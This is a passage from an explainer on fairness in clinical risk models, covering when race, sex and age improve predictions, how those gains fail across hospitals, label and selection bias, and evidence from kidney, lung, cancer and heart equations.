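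If the method finds such a subgroup, it tests whether a change in only a few variables could explain the increase. It keeps every explanation that the data do not reject, so with a small sample many wrong explanations can remain, and a person has to investigate them. *Why did the Model Fail?* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2023) also attributes a drop in performance to specific shifts, but its method requires the analyst to know the causal graph.

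### When equal performance is the wrong target

Pfohl and colleagues examined six ways in which subgroups can differ in their features, their outcomes or the relationship between the two. In each case, even the best possible model could perform better for some subgroups than for others. In the example with two scores, the scores are correct for both age groups, and accuracy is lower for older patients only because more of them have a 40% risk. The hospital could equalize accuracy by misclassifying another 150 of every 1,000 younger patients, but this would help nobody.

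This argument relies on the assumption, which Pfohl and colleagues state explicitly, that accurate prediction serves every subgroup's interests. That assumption can fail when some patients needed to return but could not get care, because a model that accurately predicts recorded returns will underestimate their need. The assumption is also easier to defend when the hospital can help everyone above the threshold than when patients compete for a few nurse visits.

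Explaining a gap does not remove its consequences. In the same example, the model misses half of the younger patients who return and a fifth of the older ones. Retraining it on the same information would not help, because the scores are already correct. The hospital could look for features that better predict which younger patients will return, or offer younger patients some follow-up that does not depend on the score.

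## When a sensitive attribute improves prediction and when that gain fails to transfer

Giving a model a sensitive attribute such as race, sex or age can improve its predictions for every subgroup in the source population, but can make them worse at another hospital. The result depends on what the attribute stands for and whether it stands for the same thing in both places.

### When the attribute adds information

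The attribute can improve a model only if people with the same features have different risks in different subgroups. If younger and older patients with identical records return equally often, adding age will not help. For ideal models, adding A reduces the expected squared error by

$$E\big[(E[Y \mid X,A]-E[Y \mid X])^2\big]$$

which is the average squared difference between the group-aware and group-blind predictions. In the earlier example with a 90/10 training mix, two subgroups had the same features but risks of 10% and 20%, and the group-blind model predicted 11% for everyone. Adding A reduces the squared error by 0.9 × 0.01² + 0.1 × 0.09² = 0.0009, which is less than 1% of the group-blind model's error of 0.098. The overall gain looks negligible, although it corrects a 9-point error for the smaller subgroup.

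Pfohl and colleagues work out when the attribute helps by treating differences between subgroups like shifts between two populations. They add a case called presentation shift, in which the outcome is equally common in both subgroups but occurs with different features.

| Difference between subgroups | Example | Does A improve prediction? | Is an ideal group-blind model calibrated in each subgroup? |
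|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | Older patients have more illnesses, but equally ill patients return equally often | No | Yes |
| Prevalence shift | A disease is more common in one subgroup but causes the same symptoms in both | Yes | No |
| Outcome shift | Patients with the same records return more often in one subgroup because fewer have help at home | Yes | No |
| Presentation shift | A disease is equally common in men and women but causes different symptoms | Yes | No |

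An ideal group-aware model is calibrated in every subgroup in all four cases.

The prevalence case may be surprising, since the disease looks the same in both subgroups. In the simulation by Pfohl and colleagues, 50% of one subgroup and 10% of the other have the outcome. A single test result averages 1 in people with the outcome and −1 in people without it, with a standard deviation of 1. A result of 0 is equally likely with or without the outcome, so it leaves each person's risk at the subgroup's prevalence, 50% or 10%. With subgroups of equal size, a group-blind model predicts 30% for both. At a threshold of 50%, the ideal models would perform as follows:

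| | 50% subgroup, group-blind | 50% subgroup, group-aware | 10% subgroup, group-blind | 10% subgroup, group-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 72% | 84% | 72% | 46% |
| False positive rate | 8% | 16% | 8% | 2% |
| Error rate | 18% | 16% | 10% | 7% |

The group-aware model makes fewer errors in both subgroups, but its sensitivity differs by 38 points between them. The group-blind model satisfies equalized odds exactly, so a hospital that chose by the equalized odds gap would pick the model that is less accurate in both subgroups. The hospital might still have a reason to pick it, because the group-aware model misses more than half of the people with the outcome in the 10% subgroup.

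Pfohl and colleagues trained boosted trees on 50,000 simulated people for each case and tested them on 20,000 others. The results mostly matched the theory. Adding the sensitive attribute improved the predicted probabilities overall and within subgroups in every case except covariate shift, and the C-statistic did not fall. Sensitivity and specificity did not both improve, and often one rose while the other fell. A hospital that looked only at sensitivity could therefore mistake a better model for a worse one.

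### Race and ethnicity in census predictions

The same researchers compared models with and without a combined race and ethnicity variable on Californian census data from 2013 to 2018. The income task covered about 950,000 people and the public insurance task about 730,000. The variable improved predictions of public insurance for nearly all subgroups, but improved income predictions less.

| Share with the outcome | Asian | Black | Hispanic | Multiracial | Other | White |
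|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 | 45% | 33% | 20% | 37% | 30% | 50% |
| Public health insurance | 29% | 51% | 39% | 32% | 40% | 30% |

The groups differ more in income than in insurance (a range of 30 points compared with 22), so a large difference in prevalence does not mean that the attribute will improve prediction. A likely explanation is that occupation, schooling and hours of work account for much of the difference in income. The income model's inputs also included place of birth, which partly reveals ethnicity.

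The "Other" group, which combined American Indian, Alaska Native, Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander people, had 8,910 people in the income task, less than 1% of the total. Adding the race and ethnicity variable did not correct the group's miscalibration, but fitting a separate model to each group did. Pfohl and colleagues suggest that the group was too small a part of the data for the shared model to fit it well. A boosted tree splits the data where a split most reduces total error, and a split that helps only 1% of people rarely reduces it much. When a model is fitted to the group alone, the total error is the group's own error, so every split is chosen to reduce it.

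California is large enough to support a separate model for the "Other" group. A state with a twentieth of its population might have only about 450 people in that group, so a separate model could fit chance patterns. A separate model also treats Pacific Islanders and American Indians, two distinct populations, as one.

### How the gain can reverse

Suppose a developer trains both kinds of model on the 90/10 mix. At a new hospital, the larger subgroup's risk is still 10%, but the smaller subgroup's is 12% instead of 20%.

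| | Risk in source | Risk in target | Group-aware prediction | Group-blind prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger subgroup | 10% | 10% | 10% (correct) | 11% (1 point too high) |
| Smaller subgroup | 20% | 12% | 20% (8 points too high) | 11% (1 point too low) |

In the target population, the group-blind model's predictions are much closer to the true risk for the smaller subgroup. If the hospital uses the group-aware model and flags patients at a predicted risk of 15%, it will send nurses to everyone in the smaller subgroup with these features, and patients at higher risk may lose those visits.

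For the smaller subgroup, the group-aware model predicts a risk of 20% and the group-blind model predicts 11%, so the group-aware prediction is closer only if the subgroup's risk in the target is above 15.5%. The attribute's effect can therefore shrink somewhat before including it makes predictions for this subgroup less accurate. If the risk fell to 17%, the group-aware prediction would be 3 points too high and the group-blind prediction 6 points too low.

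The group-blind model's success in this example is partly luck. If the developer had used a 50/50 mix, the model would have predicted 15% for everyone, which is 3 points too high for the smaller subgroup and 5 points too high for the larger.

### Effects of race and effects of age

The difference between the subgroups in this example could come from an unrecorded factor. Suppose patients with a regular doctor have an 8% risk of return, and those without one have a 28% risk. In the source, 10% of the larger subgroup and 60% of the smaller one have no regular doctor.

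| | No regular doctor | Risk of return |
|---|---|---|
| Larger subgroup, both hospitals | 10% | 0.9 × 8% + 0.1 × 28% = 10% |
| Smaller subgroup, source | 60% | 0.4 × 8% + 0.6 × 28% = 20% |
| Smaller subgroup, target | 20% | 0.8 × 8% + 0.2 × 28% = 12% |

The two hospitals differ only in patients' access to doctors, perhaps because the target has a community clinic. Having a doctor has the same effect in both, so a model that included access to a doctor would be right in both places without using race.

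Some effects of race are likely to transfer badly, mainly because the insurance and care that race often stands for depend on local policy. Some effects of age are biological, such as the gradual loss of kidney function, and persist whichever hospital a person goes to. Others are as local as those of race. For example, a model that had learned how Medicare eligibility at 65 affects hospital use would be wrong in a country without such a rule.

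The census results give some indirect support for the concern about race. Race and ethnicity helped most in predicting public insurance, which depends partly on each state's rules. Pfohl and colleagues used only data from California, so their experiment does not show whether the gain would hold in another state.

Age may also transfer badly. The skin-condition model's accuracy gap between age groups was much wider in Colombia, but differences in the photographs or the mix of conditions could have caused this even if the effect of age had stayed the same.

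A direct test would be to fit the same model at many hospitals and compare how much the coefficients for race and age vary beyond chance. The study of mortality models at 179 hospitals did not allow this comparison because race was not an input. For now, it seems better to examine what an attribute stands for in a particular model than to assume that age is safe and race is not.

### Causal features

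If unstable stand-ins cause the problem, a developer might keep only features that cause the outcome. *Do Causal Predictors Generalize Better to New Domains?* (Nastl and Hardt, 2024) tested this idea on 16 tabular tasks in health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. For each task, the study trained models on one population using only the features that influence the outcome, and compared them with models that used every available feature.

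The models with all the features were more accurate in every task, in both the original population and the new one, and their accuracy did not fall more between the two. Nastl and Hardt also tried algorithms that search for causal features automatically, but these either failed to run or chose features that did no better than those the researchers chose.

*A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, a 2025 reply, disputes what this experiment shows. It points out that the relationship between several of the "causal" features and the outcome changed in the new population, while some non-causal features were stable. On this reading, the experiment shows that the assumptions behind causal prediction failed in these datasets, and does not test what happens when they hold. This is a fair objection to a general conclusion about causality, but it helps a developer little, because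 the developer also has to choose features without knowing which relationships will change.

Salaudeen (2024) argues in *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* that a dataset is a useful test only if it contains misleading associations that reverse or become much weaker in the new population. The example with risks of 20% and 12% has this property, but many benchmark datasets may not. Nastl and Hardt's results are therefore good evidence against removing every non-causal feature as a routine precaution. They are weaker evidence about race, because they concern whole sets of features and average accuracy, which hardly changes when there is an error in a small subgroup.

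### Proxies for the attribute

Other features can reveal a patient's race even after the race column is removed. Language, postcode and type of insurance might together identify most members of a subgroup. Suppose that 95% of the source patients with a certain combination of these features belong to the subgroup with a 20% risk, and the other 5% to the subgroup with a 10% risk. By the mixture formula, the group-blind model predicts 19.5% for these patients, almost the same as the 20% that a group-aware model predicts for the higher-risk subgroup. At the hospital where that subgroup's risk has fallen to 12%, the group-blind prediction is 7.5 points too high for its members. Leaving out the attribute protected the model in the earlier example only because the other features did not reveal the subgroup.

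Proxies can also fail where the attribute itself would not. If most patients with the same language and postcode type at the new hospital are in the 10% subgroup, the group-blind model still gives them a score of 19.5%. A group-aware model that had learned 10% and 20% would give most of them the correct score.

In simulations by Pfohl and colleagues, group-aware and group-blind models were equally well calibrated when the features nearly identified the subgroup. A developer can check for this by training a second model to predict the sensitive attribute A from the features X. Removing A will change little if that model is almost perfectly accurate, but it will matter if the model does only slightly better than chance and the outcome depends on A given X.

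The effect on fairness is also hard to predict. Monjezi, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of Fairness Practices*, examined the common advice to drop the sensitive attribute. They inferred several causal graphs for each of six datasets, all fitting the data about equally well. In one graph for the Adult dataset, for example, sex influences occupation, and in another the direction is reversed. They generated new data from each graph and trained models with and without the attribute. Dropping sex from the Adult models narrowed the gap in true positive rates in some of the generated datasets and widened it in others.

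Monjezi and colleagues searched for pairs of datasets with conflicting results, so their work does not show how often dropping the attribute backfires. They also assume that their graphs omit no important variable. But if similar datasets can give opposite results, a smaller gap in the source does not justify removing sex as an input at a new site.

Medical images are an extreme case of proxies, because a developer cannot remove information about race from an X-ray by deleting a column. In *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found that chest X-ray models trained to detect disease also encoded patients' age, race and sex. Training methods that discouraged this could close subgroup gaps at the original site. But for 5 of 16 combinations of disease and attribute, models that were fairer at that site tended to be less fair elsewhere. Models that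 encoded less demographic information were often fairer at new sites, which suggests that some of what models learn about subgroups does not transfer.

### Selection into the training data

The attribute can also look useful because of how people entered the training data. Suppose two subgroups of equal size have the same features and the same 20% risk, and records are missing from the training data at the same rates as in the earlier testing example.

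| Per 1,000 people | First subgroup | Second subgroup |
|---|---|---|
| With the outcome, in the database | 100 of 200 | 50 of 200 |
| Without the outcome, in the database | 640 of 800 | 640 of 800 |
| Apparent risk | 100/740 = 14% | 50/690 = 7% |

A group-aware model learns that the second subgroup has half the risk of the first, although their true risks are equal. A group-blind model predicts 150/1,430 = 10% for both. All these predictions are too low, but the group-aware model makes the largest error, for the second subgroup, whose records were least complete. Testing on more data from the same database would not reveal the problem, because the group-aware model predicts those records better than the group-blind model does.

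Other kinds of selection do less damage. An ideal group-aware model stays correct if selection depends only on features or only on the subgroup. If selection depends only on the outcome, the model's scores are wrong, but a given score still corresponds to the same true risk in every subgroup, so one correction can fix the scores for everyone. For example, if the database includes 80% of people with the outcome and 40% of those without it, the odds double. A true risk of 10% becomes 18% and a true risk of 20% becomes 33% in every subgroup.

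### People made worse off by personalization

Even without a change of population, a group-aware model can make some subgroups worse off. Ustun, Liu and Parkes (2019), in *Fairness without Harm*, propose two conditions for using sensitive attributes where doing so is legal and people benefit from accurate predictions. With R_a(h) for the error rate of model h in subgroup a, h_a for the model assigned to that subgroup and h_0 for the group-blind model, the conditions are

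$$R_a(h_a) \le R_a(h_0) \qquad\text{and}\qquad R_a(h_a) \le R_a(h_b)\ \text{ for every other subgroup } b$$

Rationality means that a subgroup does at least as well as it would if the model ignored the attribute. Envy-freeness means that its members would not get better predictions by claiming to belong to another subgroup. Both conditions concern averages, so some individuals can still be worse off.

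A common way to violate these conditions is to add one adjustment for sex and another for age. *When Personalization Harms Performance* (Suriyakumar, Ghassemi and Ustun, 2022) gives an example with 101 people, in which all the young men and older women have the condition and none of the young women or older men do. A model without sex or age predicts that nobody has it and makes 50 errors. Adding the two adjustments reduces the errors to 24, but all of them are on young women, for whom the first model was always right. The adjustment for being young must be large enough to flag young men, and the one for being female large enough to flag older women, so young women receive both increases and are flagged too.

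The same researchers found a milder version in real data on sleep apnea. They added sex and age group to a logistic regression:

| Group | People | Error without sex and age | Error with sex and age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women under 30 | 48 | 38.1% | 26.8% |
| Men under 30 | 49 | 23.9% | 26.7% |
| Women 30 to 60 | 304 | 30.3% | 29.1% |
| Men 30 to 60 | 447 | 15.4% | 15.2% |
| Women over 60 | 123 | 19.3% | 21.9% |
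| Men over 60 | 181 | 11.0% | 8.2% |
| Everyone | 1,152 | 20.4% | 19.4% |

These are errors on the training data, though the researchers report similar effects on test data. The losses are small, equivalent to one or two people for men under 30 (2.8 points) and about three for women over 60.

Suriyakumar and colleagues used this kind of logistic regression on six clinical datasets and found at least one significant violation in error rates in four of them, at a 10% significance level. Without a correction for multiple tests, four to six tests at that level would give at least one false alarm in about 35% to 45% of datasets, so the true number of datasets with violations could be lower.

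In another dataset, of 2,066 intensive-care patients with acute kidney injury, adding sex and race improved mortality predictions overall but made them significantly worse for Black men and for men in the "other" racial category. The model was also wrong about more than half of the Black women, and a separate model for them did much better. These results come from a test set of only about 400 people in six groups. Suriyakumar and colleagues conclude that developers should include race only when there is evidence that it improves predictions, but still collect it to measure performance. They also warn that a race variable can make differences caused by social conditions look like fixed traits.

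Separate models avoid the problem with adjustments, because each one can fit its own subgroup. *Decoupled Classifiers for Fair and Efficient Machine Learning* (Dwork, Immorlica and colleagues, 2017) made an early case for them. But each model needs enough data from its subgroup. When Ustun and colleagues fitted a separate logistic regression to every subgroup, they found violations in three of five datasets.

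Their own method starts with one shared model and divides people by one attribute at a time. It then uses held-out data to discard any arrangement in which a subgroup would do significantly better with the shared model or another subgroup's model. It had no significant violations of this condition in any of the five datasets. On the sleep apnea data, it used two models for six subgroups and improved accuracy by up to 31 points for one of them. However, the method rules out an arrangement only when the data show significant harm, so it can miss harm to a small subgroup.

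A model that passes these tests in the source is not guaranteed to pass them in the target. In the example with risks of 20% and 12%, the smaller subgroup benefits from the group-aware model at the first hospital but would be better off with the group-blind model at the second. A hospital that receives a group-aware model should therefore also ask for the group-blind version and compare the two within each subgroup of its own patients.

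This comparison needs fewer patients than a comparison between subgroups because both models score the same people. Suppose the two models disagree about 40 of 500 older patients, and the group-aware model is right about 28 of them, making it 3.2 points more accurate. If the hospital had tested each model on a different 500 patients, the uncertainty in the difference in accuracy would be about ±5 points, too large to detect this gain. McNemar's test, which Ustun and colleagues use, is based only on the 40 disagreements. If the models were equally accurate, a split at least as uneven as 28 to 12 would occur about 2% of the time.

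## Evidence on using race, sex and age in clinical risk models

American doctors, researchers and health systems disagree about whether clinical risk models should use race. Many want to remove it from every model. Others would keep it where it leads to better decisions, or replace it with measures of what it stands for, such as poverty or ancestry. Some researchers have calculated that the choice often makes little difference to patients. People disagree partly because they generalize from different models. Using race in the kidney function equation delayed transplants for Black patients, but using it in a breast cancer model helps to identify Black women who will develop advanced disease.

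### The case for removing race

Advocates of removing race from clinical tools argue that it is a social category that medicine has mistaken for a biological one. Deidra Crews, president of the American Society of Nephrology, says in Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Race is Not Biology* (2025) that society determines who is Black and that no blood test could. Some diseases are more common among people with certain genetic ancestry, but *Use of Race in Clinical Diagnosis and Decision Making*, a brief from the health policy organization KFF, notes that ancestry corresponds poorly to the usual racial categories. The Digital Medicine Society, which publishes a guide to removing race from clinical tools, responds to the objection that removal makes care less individual by recommending the use of the most relevant evidence about each patient instead of a broad category.

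In *Guidance for unbiased predictive information for healthcare decision-making and equity (GUIDE)*, Ladin, Cuddeback and colleagues describe three harms that using race can cause even when a model is accurate. It conflicts with the principle that nobody should be treated differently because of race. It can also support false beliefs about innate racial differences, and it may weaken patients' trust in doctors, although they know of no direct evidence for the last. These objections still apply when race improves calibration, so someone who gives them enough weight could accept a less accurate model that omits race.

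### The kidney and lung equations

Doctors estimate kidney function from creatinine, a waste product of muscle that healthy kidneys remove from the blood. The estimate, called eGFR, falls as kidney disease gets worse. Older equations raised it for Black patients on the assumption that they have more muscle and produce more creatinine. The Children's Hospital Association's *Eliminating Race-Based Medicine* (2024) says this assumption can delay diagnosis and referral for a transplant.

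Suppose the adjustment adds 16% to Black patients' eGFR, and patients can join the transplant waiting list at an eGFR of 20 or below. If a Black and a White patient both have an unadjusted estimate of 18, the White patient can join, but the Black patient can't because the adjusted estimate is 20.9. The Black patient has to wait until the unadjusted estimate falls to about 17.2. If that estimate falls by 2 points a year, the adjustment delays eligibility by about 17 months.

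Switching to a race-free equation at twelve Philadelphia-area health systems moved 721 patients onto or up the kidney transplant list, according to *Health systems remove race from clinical algorithms*, a report from AONL, an organization of nurse leaders. Of these patients, 63 received a kidney during 2023, according to DELCO.Today's *Regional Coalition of Health Systems Announces End of Race Adjustments* (2024). Some of the 63 might have received one anyway. The new equation did not increase the supply of kidneys, so other patients probably waited longer. But if the old equation had wrongly kept Black patients off the list or too low on it, moving them up corrects that error.

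A lower estimate of kidney function can bring a transplant referral sooner, but it can also lead a doctor to reduce the dose of a drug that the kidneys clear, or to avoid the drug altogether. An error in either direction can therefore harm the patient.

The lung equations had a similar problem. A spirometer measures how much air a person can blow out, and the software compares this with the amount expected for someone of the same age, sex and height. Race-adjusted equations set the expected amount lower for Black patients. If a patient blows out 2.4 litres, that is 80% of an expected 3.0 litres but 92% of a race-adjusted 2.6 litres. A doctor who sees the higher percentage could miss lung disease, but a surgeon who requires a minimum percentage before operating might accept the patient at 92% and refuse at 80%.

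### A label that records past decisions

Licoppe, An and colleagues (2026) provide newer evidence for removing race in *Assessing the effect of race on machine learning models predicting hospital admissions*. They used 376,211 emergency visits to a Boston hospital to train neural networks that predict whether doctors will admit a patient. The inputs included age, sex, vital signs, urgency and the main complaint, and one version also used race. They trained each version 50 times and averaged the predictions to reduce the influence of chance.

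| | White | Black | Hispanic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits that ended in admission | 43% | 29% | 25% |
| Sensitivity without race | 64.7% | 53.5% | 48.9% |
| Sensitivity with race | 65.4% | 43.2% | 38.9% |
| False positive rate without race | 17.1% | 11.5% | 10.1% |
| False positive rate with race | 17.9% | 7.1% | 5.8% |

Adding race left the overall C-statistic almost unchanged (0.839 with race, 0.838 without) but reduced sensitivity by about 10 points for Black and Hispanic patients. Licoppe and colleagues warn that such a model could underestimate these patients' need for admission.

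The false positive rates also fell. In the validation data, the model that included race flagged about 735 fewer Black patients whom doctors had admitted and about 775 fewer whom they had sent home. Accuracy for Black patients rose slightly, from 78.6% to 78.8%. The model that included race was therefore no worse if the doctors' decisions were correct, and its lower sensitivity is a serious problem only if doctors had sent home Black patients who needed admission.

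The model could not detect such mistakes because it was trained to predict the doctors' own decisions. This is an example of label bias, in which errors in the recorded outcome differ between subgroups. Suppose that patients with the same recorded features fall into two equally large groups, and 40% of each group need admission. Doctors admit everyone who needs it in the first group but only 28 of every 40 who need it in the second.

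| | Need admission | Recorded as admitted | Group-aware prediction | Group-blind prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First group | 40% | 40% | 40% | 34% |
| Second group | 40% | 28% | 28% | 34% |

The group-aware model repeats the doctors' error in full, so its prediction for the second group is 12 points too low. As in the earlier example with missing records, this model would score better in a test on the same data. Without race, the prediction is 6 points too low for both groups, so dropping race reduces the harm to the second group but does not correct the errors in the label. Ladin and colleagues give the example of models that predict the cost of care as a stand-in for the need for care, which underestimated the needs of Black patients.

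The Boston data have no independent measure of need, so label bias is only one possible explanation. Doctors may have admitted some White patients unnecessarily, in which case the lower scores for other groups would be closer to their true need. Patients may also have refused or insisted on admission, and insurance records were incomplete. A follow-up study could check whether the Black patients who lost their flag later died or returned more often than White patients with similar scores.

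### The case for keeping race where it improves decisions

Defenders of race-aware models argue that patients with equal risk should receive equal treatment. If Black patients have a higher risk than White patients with the same recorded features, a model that omits race underestimates Black patients' risk. On this view, omitting race ignores whatever causes the excess risk. The argument does not require race to be biological, because a variable can predict an outcome without causing it.

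The Breast Cancer Surveillance Consortium has a model that estimates the risk of advanced breast cancer over six years and helps women decide how often to have a mammogram and whether to have extra imaging. Kerlikowske, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of race and ethnicity on advanced breast cancer risk prediction model*, fitted it with and without race and ethnicity, using 3.3 million screening examinations of 931,186 women. They counted women in the top quarter of predicted risk as intermediate or high risk. These are the results for annual screening:

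| | Black women, with race | Black women, without race | Asian women, with race | Asian women, without race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cases ÷ observed cases | 1.00 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 1.28 |
| All women classed as intermediate or high risk | 58.5% | 24.1% | 3.4% | 10.2% |
| Women with advanced cancer who had been classed as intermediate or high risk | 75.3% | 47.5% | 6.1% | 16.7% |

Without race, the model predicted only 61% of the advanced cancers that occurred in Black women, and 28% more than occurred in Asian women. Removing race hardly changed how well the model ranked women by risk (its discrimination). The overall C-statistic was 0.682 with race and 0.677 without, and among Black women it was very slightly higher without race. But the model without race underestimated the risk of nearly all Black women.

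The ratios of exactly 1.00 are weaker evidence than they seem, because a logistic regression with a term for each racial group makes the expected and observed totals match in the data it is fitted to, whether or not they would match elsewhere. The 0.61 does show how much the other risk factors (including age, family history, body mass index and breast density) left unexplained.

Classifying more women as higher risk also has drawbacks. Suppose 50 of every 10,000 Black women develop advanced cancer within six years. By the study's percentages, the model with race would class about 5,850 of the 10,000 as intermediate or high risk, including 38 of the 50. Without race, it would class 2,410 that way, including 24 of the 50. Including race would therefore lead doctors to discuss extra screening with about 3,400 more women, of whom 14 would develop advanced cancer. Kerlikowske and colleagues favour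 keeping race, but they did not measure harms such as unnecessary biopsies or try to find the best threshold.

Studies of other cancers have had similar results. Khor and colleagues found that leaving race and ethnicity out of colorectal cancer models worsened calibration, which could lead to inappropriate care for some groups. Kerlikowske and colleagues report that removing race from a lung cancer model made more Hispanic and Asian people eligible for screening but fewer Black people.

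Race can also help when another input is less reliable for one group. *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities* (Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson, 2024) studied colorectal cancer risk among 77,836 adults, most recruited at community health centres in the southeastern United States. Only 5.9% of Black participants reported a family history of the disease, compared with 8.4% of White participants, although colorectal cancer was more common among Black participants. A reported family history was associated with 74% higher odds of cancer among White participants but with no difference in odds among Black participants.

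A group-blind model has to give family history the same weight for everyone. Zink and colleagues compared it with a model that included race and let the weight of family history differ by race. The second model raised the share of Black participants in the half of the sample with the highest predicted risk from 66.1% to 74.4%. Black participants made up 69.1% of the whole sample, so the group-blind model under-represented them in that half. The C-statistic rose only from 0.606 to 0.613.

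Zink and colleagues attribute much of the difference to underreporting, but that alone is unlikely to produce a difference this large. Suppose 10% of Black participants have an affected relative, which raises their risk by 74%, and 4 in 10 of them do not report it. They would make up about 4% of the people with no recorded history and raise that group's average risk by only about 3%. The measured increase in risk would fall from 74% to about 69%, not to zero. Some participants may have mistakenly reported a relative who had a different cancer, and chance may also have contributed, since the 95% interval for Black participants included odds up to 29% higher. Whatever the cause, the adjustment may be wrong for a clinic that records family histories more carefully.

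Including race in a risk model can greatly change who is selected when a program has few places. Ladin and colleagues describe a model of diabetes risk based on 1.1 million people with prediabetes, in which Black patients had about a 35% higher risk than White patients. If a lifestyle program took the quarter of patients with the highest predicted risk, Black patients would make up 31% of participants under the model without race and 51% under the model with it.

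### Replacing race with social or biological measures

If race stands in for another factor, developers could measure that factor directly. The model would then distinguish between a Black patient with secure housing and a good local clinic and one with neither, and it could account for the same disadvantages in White patients. In kidney care, doctors can measure cystatin C, a blood protein whose level depends less on muscle than creatinine's does. Social measures are becoming easier to obtain because US regulators are pressing hospitals to ask patients about food, housing, transport, utility bills and personal safety.

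So far there is less evidence for replacing sensitive attributes with other measures than the idea's appeal might suggest. When Zink and colleagues added education, household income and insurance to their analysis, family history still predicted cancer better for White than for Black participants. Those variables describe a patient's circumstances but not how accurately a clinic recorded the family's illnesses. The developer has to measure the factor that causes the difference, which is often unknown. New measures can also bring back the original problem, for example if clinics ask some groups about housing more often than others. Genetic ancestry avoids crude racial categories, but it would not capture differences caused by poor access to care.

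### Net benefit and the number of decisions that change

Coots, Saghafian and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Considering the Value of Race and Ethnicity*, ask how much a patient gains when race makes a prediction more accurate. A better prediction helps only if it changes what the doctor and patient decide, and the size of the gain depends on how wrong the other decision would have been. They measure this as net benefit:

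$$\text{net benefit}=\frac{\text{people treated who have the disease}-t\times\text{people treated}}{\text{all people}}$$

Here "have the disease" includes people who would develop it without treatment. Treating one such person counts as 1 unit of benefit, and t is the burden of treating anyone, including side effects and inconvenience. t equals the risk threshold for treatment, because the benefits and burdens balance at that risk. With a threshold of 7.5%, treating 1,000 people who each have a 7.5% risk gives 75 units of benefit and 75 of burden, so the net benefit is zero.

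Suppose that in a population of 10,000, a model without race gives 200 people a risk of 6.5% when their true risk is 8.5%. Adding race corrects the error, and doctors treat them. Treatment brings a benefit of 200 × 8.5% = 17 units and a burden of 200 × 7.5% = 15 units. The net gain is only 2 units per 10,000 people, even though the model without race underestimated these patients' risk by nearly a quarter.

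Coots and colleagues applied this method to three established models that use race, with data from a national health survey and a lung screening trial. They created versions without race by averaging each person's predictions across racial groups with the mixture formula.

| | Heart disease | Breast cancer | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | Statins | Preventive drugs | CT screening |
| Risk threshold | 7.5% | 1.67% | 2.0% |
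| People with the same decision either way | 98% | 97% | 95% |
| Net benefit without race, per 10,000 people | 388 | 11 | 158 |
| Gain from adding race, per 10,000 people | 2.0 | 0.49 | 1.76 |

The versions without race were substantially miscalibrated, for example underestimating Black people's risk of heart disease and lung cancer. But few people were close enough to a threshold for this to change the decision, and those who were had little to gain or lose. Based on the figures for heart disease, the people whose decision changed were on average about 1 percentage point from the threshold. No racial group gained more than 17 units per 10,000 in any of the three cases.

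The result depends on the threshold being the point where the benefits and drawbacks of treatment balance. Suppose a shortage limits statins to people with a predicted risk above 12%, although everyone above 7.5% would benefit. If a model without race gives 200 people a risk of 11% when their true risk is 13%, denying them treatment loses 200 × (13% − 7.5%) = 11 units, compared with 2 in the earlier example. Coots and colleagues calculated that a 12% threshold raised the gain from using race to about 80 units per 10,000 Black patients. Patients in other groups would lose some treatment places, so the gain for the whole population would be smaller.

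Coots and colleagues assume that the models with race are correct, which favours those models, yet the gains are still small. But they also assume that treatment benefits every group equally, and the gain could be larger if it does not. Even a gain of 2 units per 10,000 people adds up to 2,000 units in a population of 10 million. The argument that race matters little is weaker when patients compete for treatment than when they can choose it freely.

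### Why the heart equations keep sex and age

The American Heart Association's PREVENT equations, which predict heart attacks, strokes and heart failure, use sex and age but not race. The older calculator estimated a higher risk for Black patients than for other patients with the same risk factors, and KFF warned that this could lead doctors to prescribe statins disproportionately to Black patients. PREVENT may be better calibrated across racial groups than the averaged models that Coots and colleagues built because, unlike them, it was trained without race and uses additional information, such as kidney function.

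Several objections to using race in risk models are weaker for age and sex, which have direct biological links to heart disease. Arteries accumulate damage over decades, and hormones and body composition differ on average between women and men. Without age, a heart model would give similar scores to a 40-year-old and a 75-year-old with the same blood pressure and cholesterol, although the older person's ten-year risk is far higher.

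Age is sometimes a stronger predictor than race, but not always. In the Boston emergency model, age was the second most influential input after the patient's complaint, and race contributed only modestly. In the breast cancer data, advanced cancer followed 0.03% of annual screens among women in their forties and 0.05% among those aged 70 to 74. The gap between White women (0.04%) and Black women (0.08%) was larger. A rule that keeps age because it predicts well would sometimes keep race too, so removing only race needs a further reason, such as the history of racial discrimination or the lack of a biological mechanism.

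Sex and age need the same checks as race. The race-free kidney equation still adjusts for both because muscle mass differs on average by sex and age, and developers once used the same kind of reasoning for race. The average difference between women and men is much better established than any difference by race, but the estimate can still be wrong for a muscular woman or a frail man. Labels can also be biased. If doctors miss heart disease more often in women, a model that uses sex will underestimate women's risk. If a hospital gives scarce treatment to the patients with the highest risk, a model that uses age will tend to favour older patients, although younger ones might gain more years of life.

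### The GUIDE recommendations

Between November 2020 and November 2021, a panel of 14 experts in fields including medicine, statistics, ethics and law tried to agree on when a clinical model may use race. They voted over five rounds and adopted 31 statements, each with the support of at least three quarters of those voting. Ladin and colleagues published the result as GUIDE. The panel objected to race in general because it encourages a racial view of medicine, but did not recommend removing it from every model. Its advice depends on the decision:

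| Purpose of the prediction | Example | When race may be an input |
|---|---|---|
| To help a patient weigh benefits and harms | Whether to have a prostate biopsy | Only if its effect is statistically robust, large enough to change some decisions, and independent of other information that doctors can obtain |
| To ration help | Who receives a scarce Covid drug | Mainly if using it would reduce disparities |

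In the biopsy example, patients want the most accurate prediction because both too many and too few biopsies cause harm. In the Covid example, each patient would prefer a high score, so the allocation may still be unfair even if the model is perfectly accurate. The biopsy example can become more like the Covid one when a hospital runs short of biopsy appointments.

The panel also recommends using patients' own descriptions of their race, telling patients when a model uses race, and reporting calibration for each racial group. Ladin and colleagues regret that some developers who recently removed race from their equations have not reported calibration by racial group.

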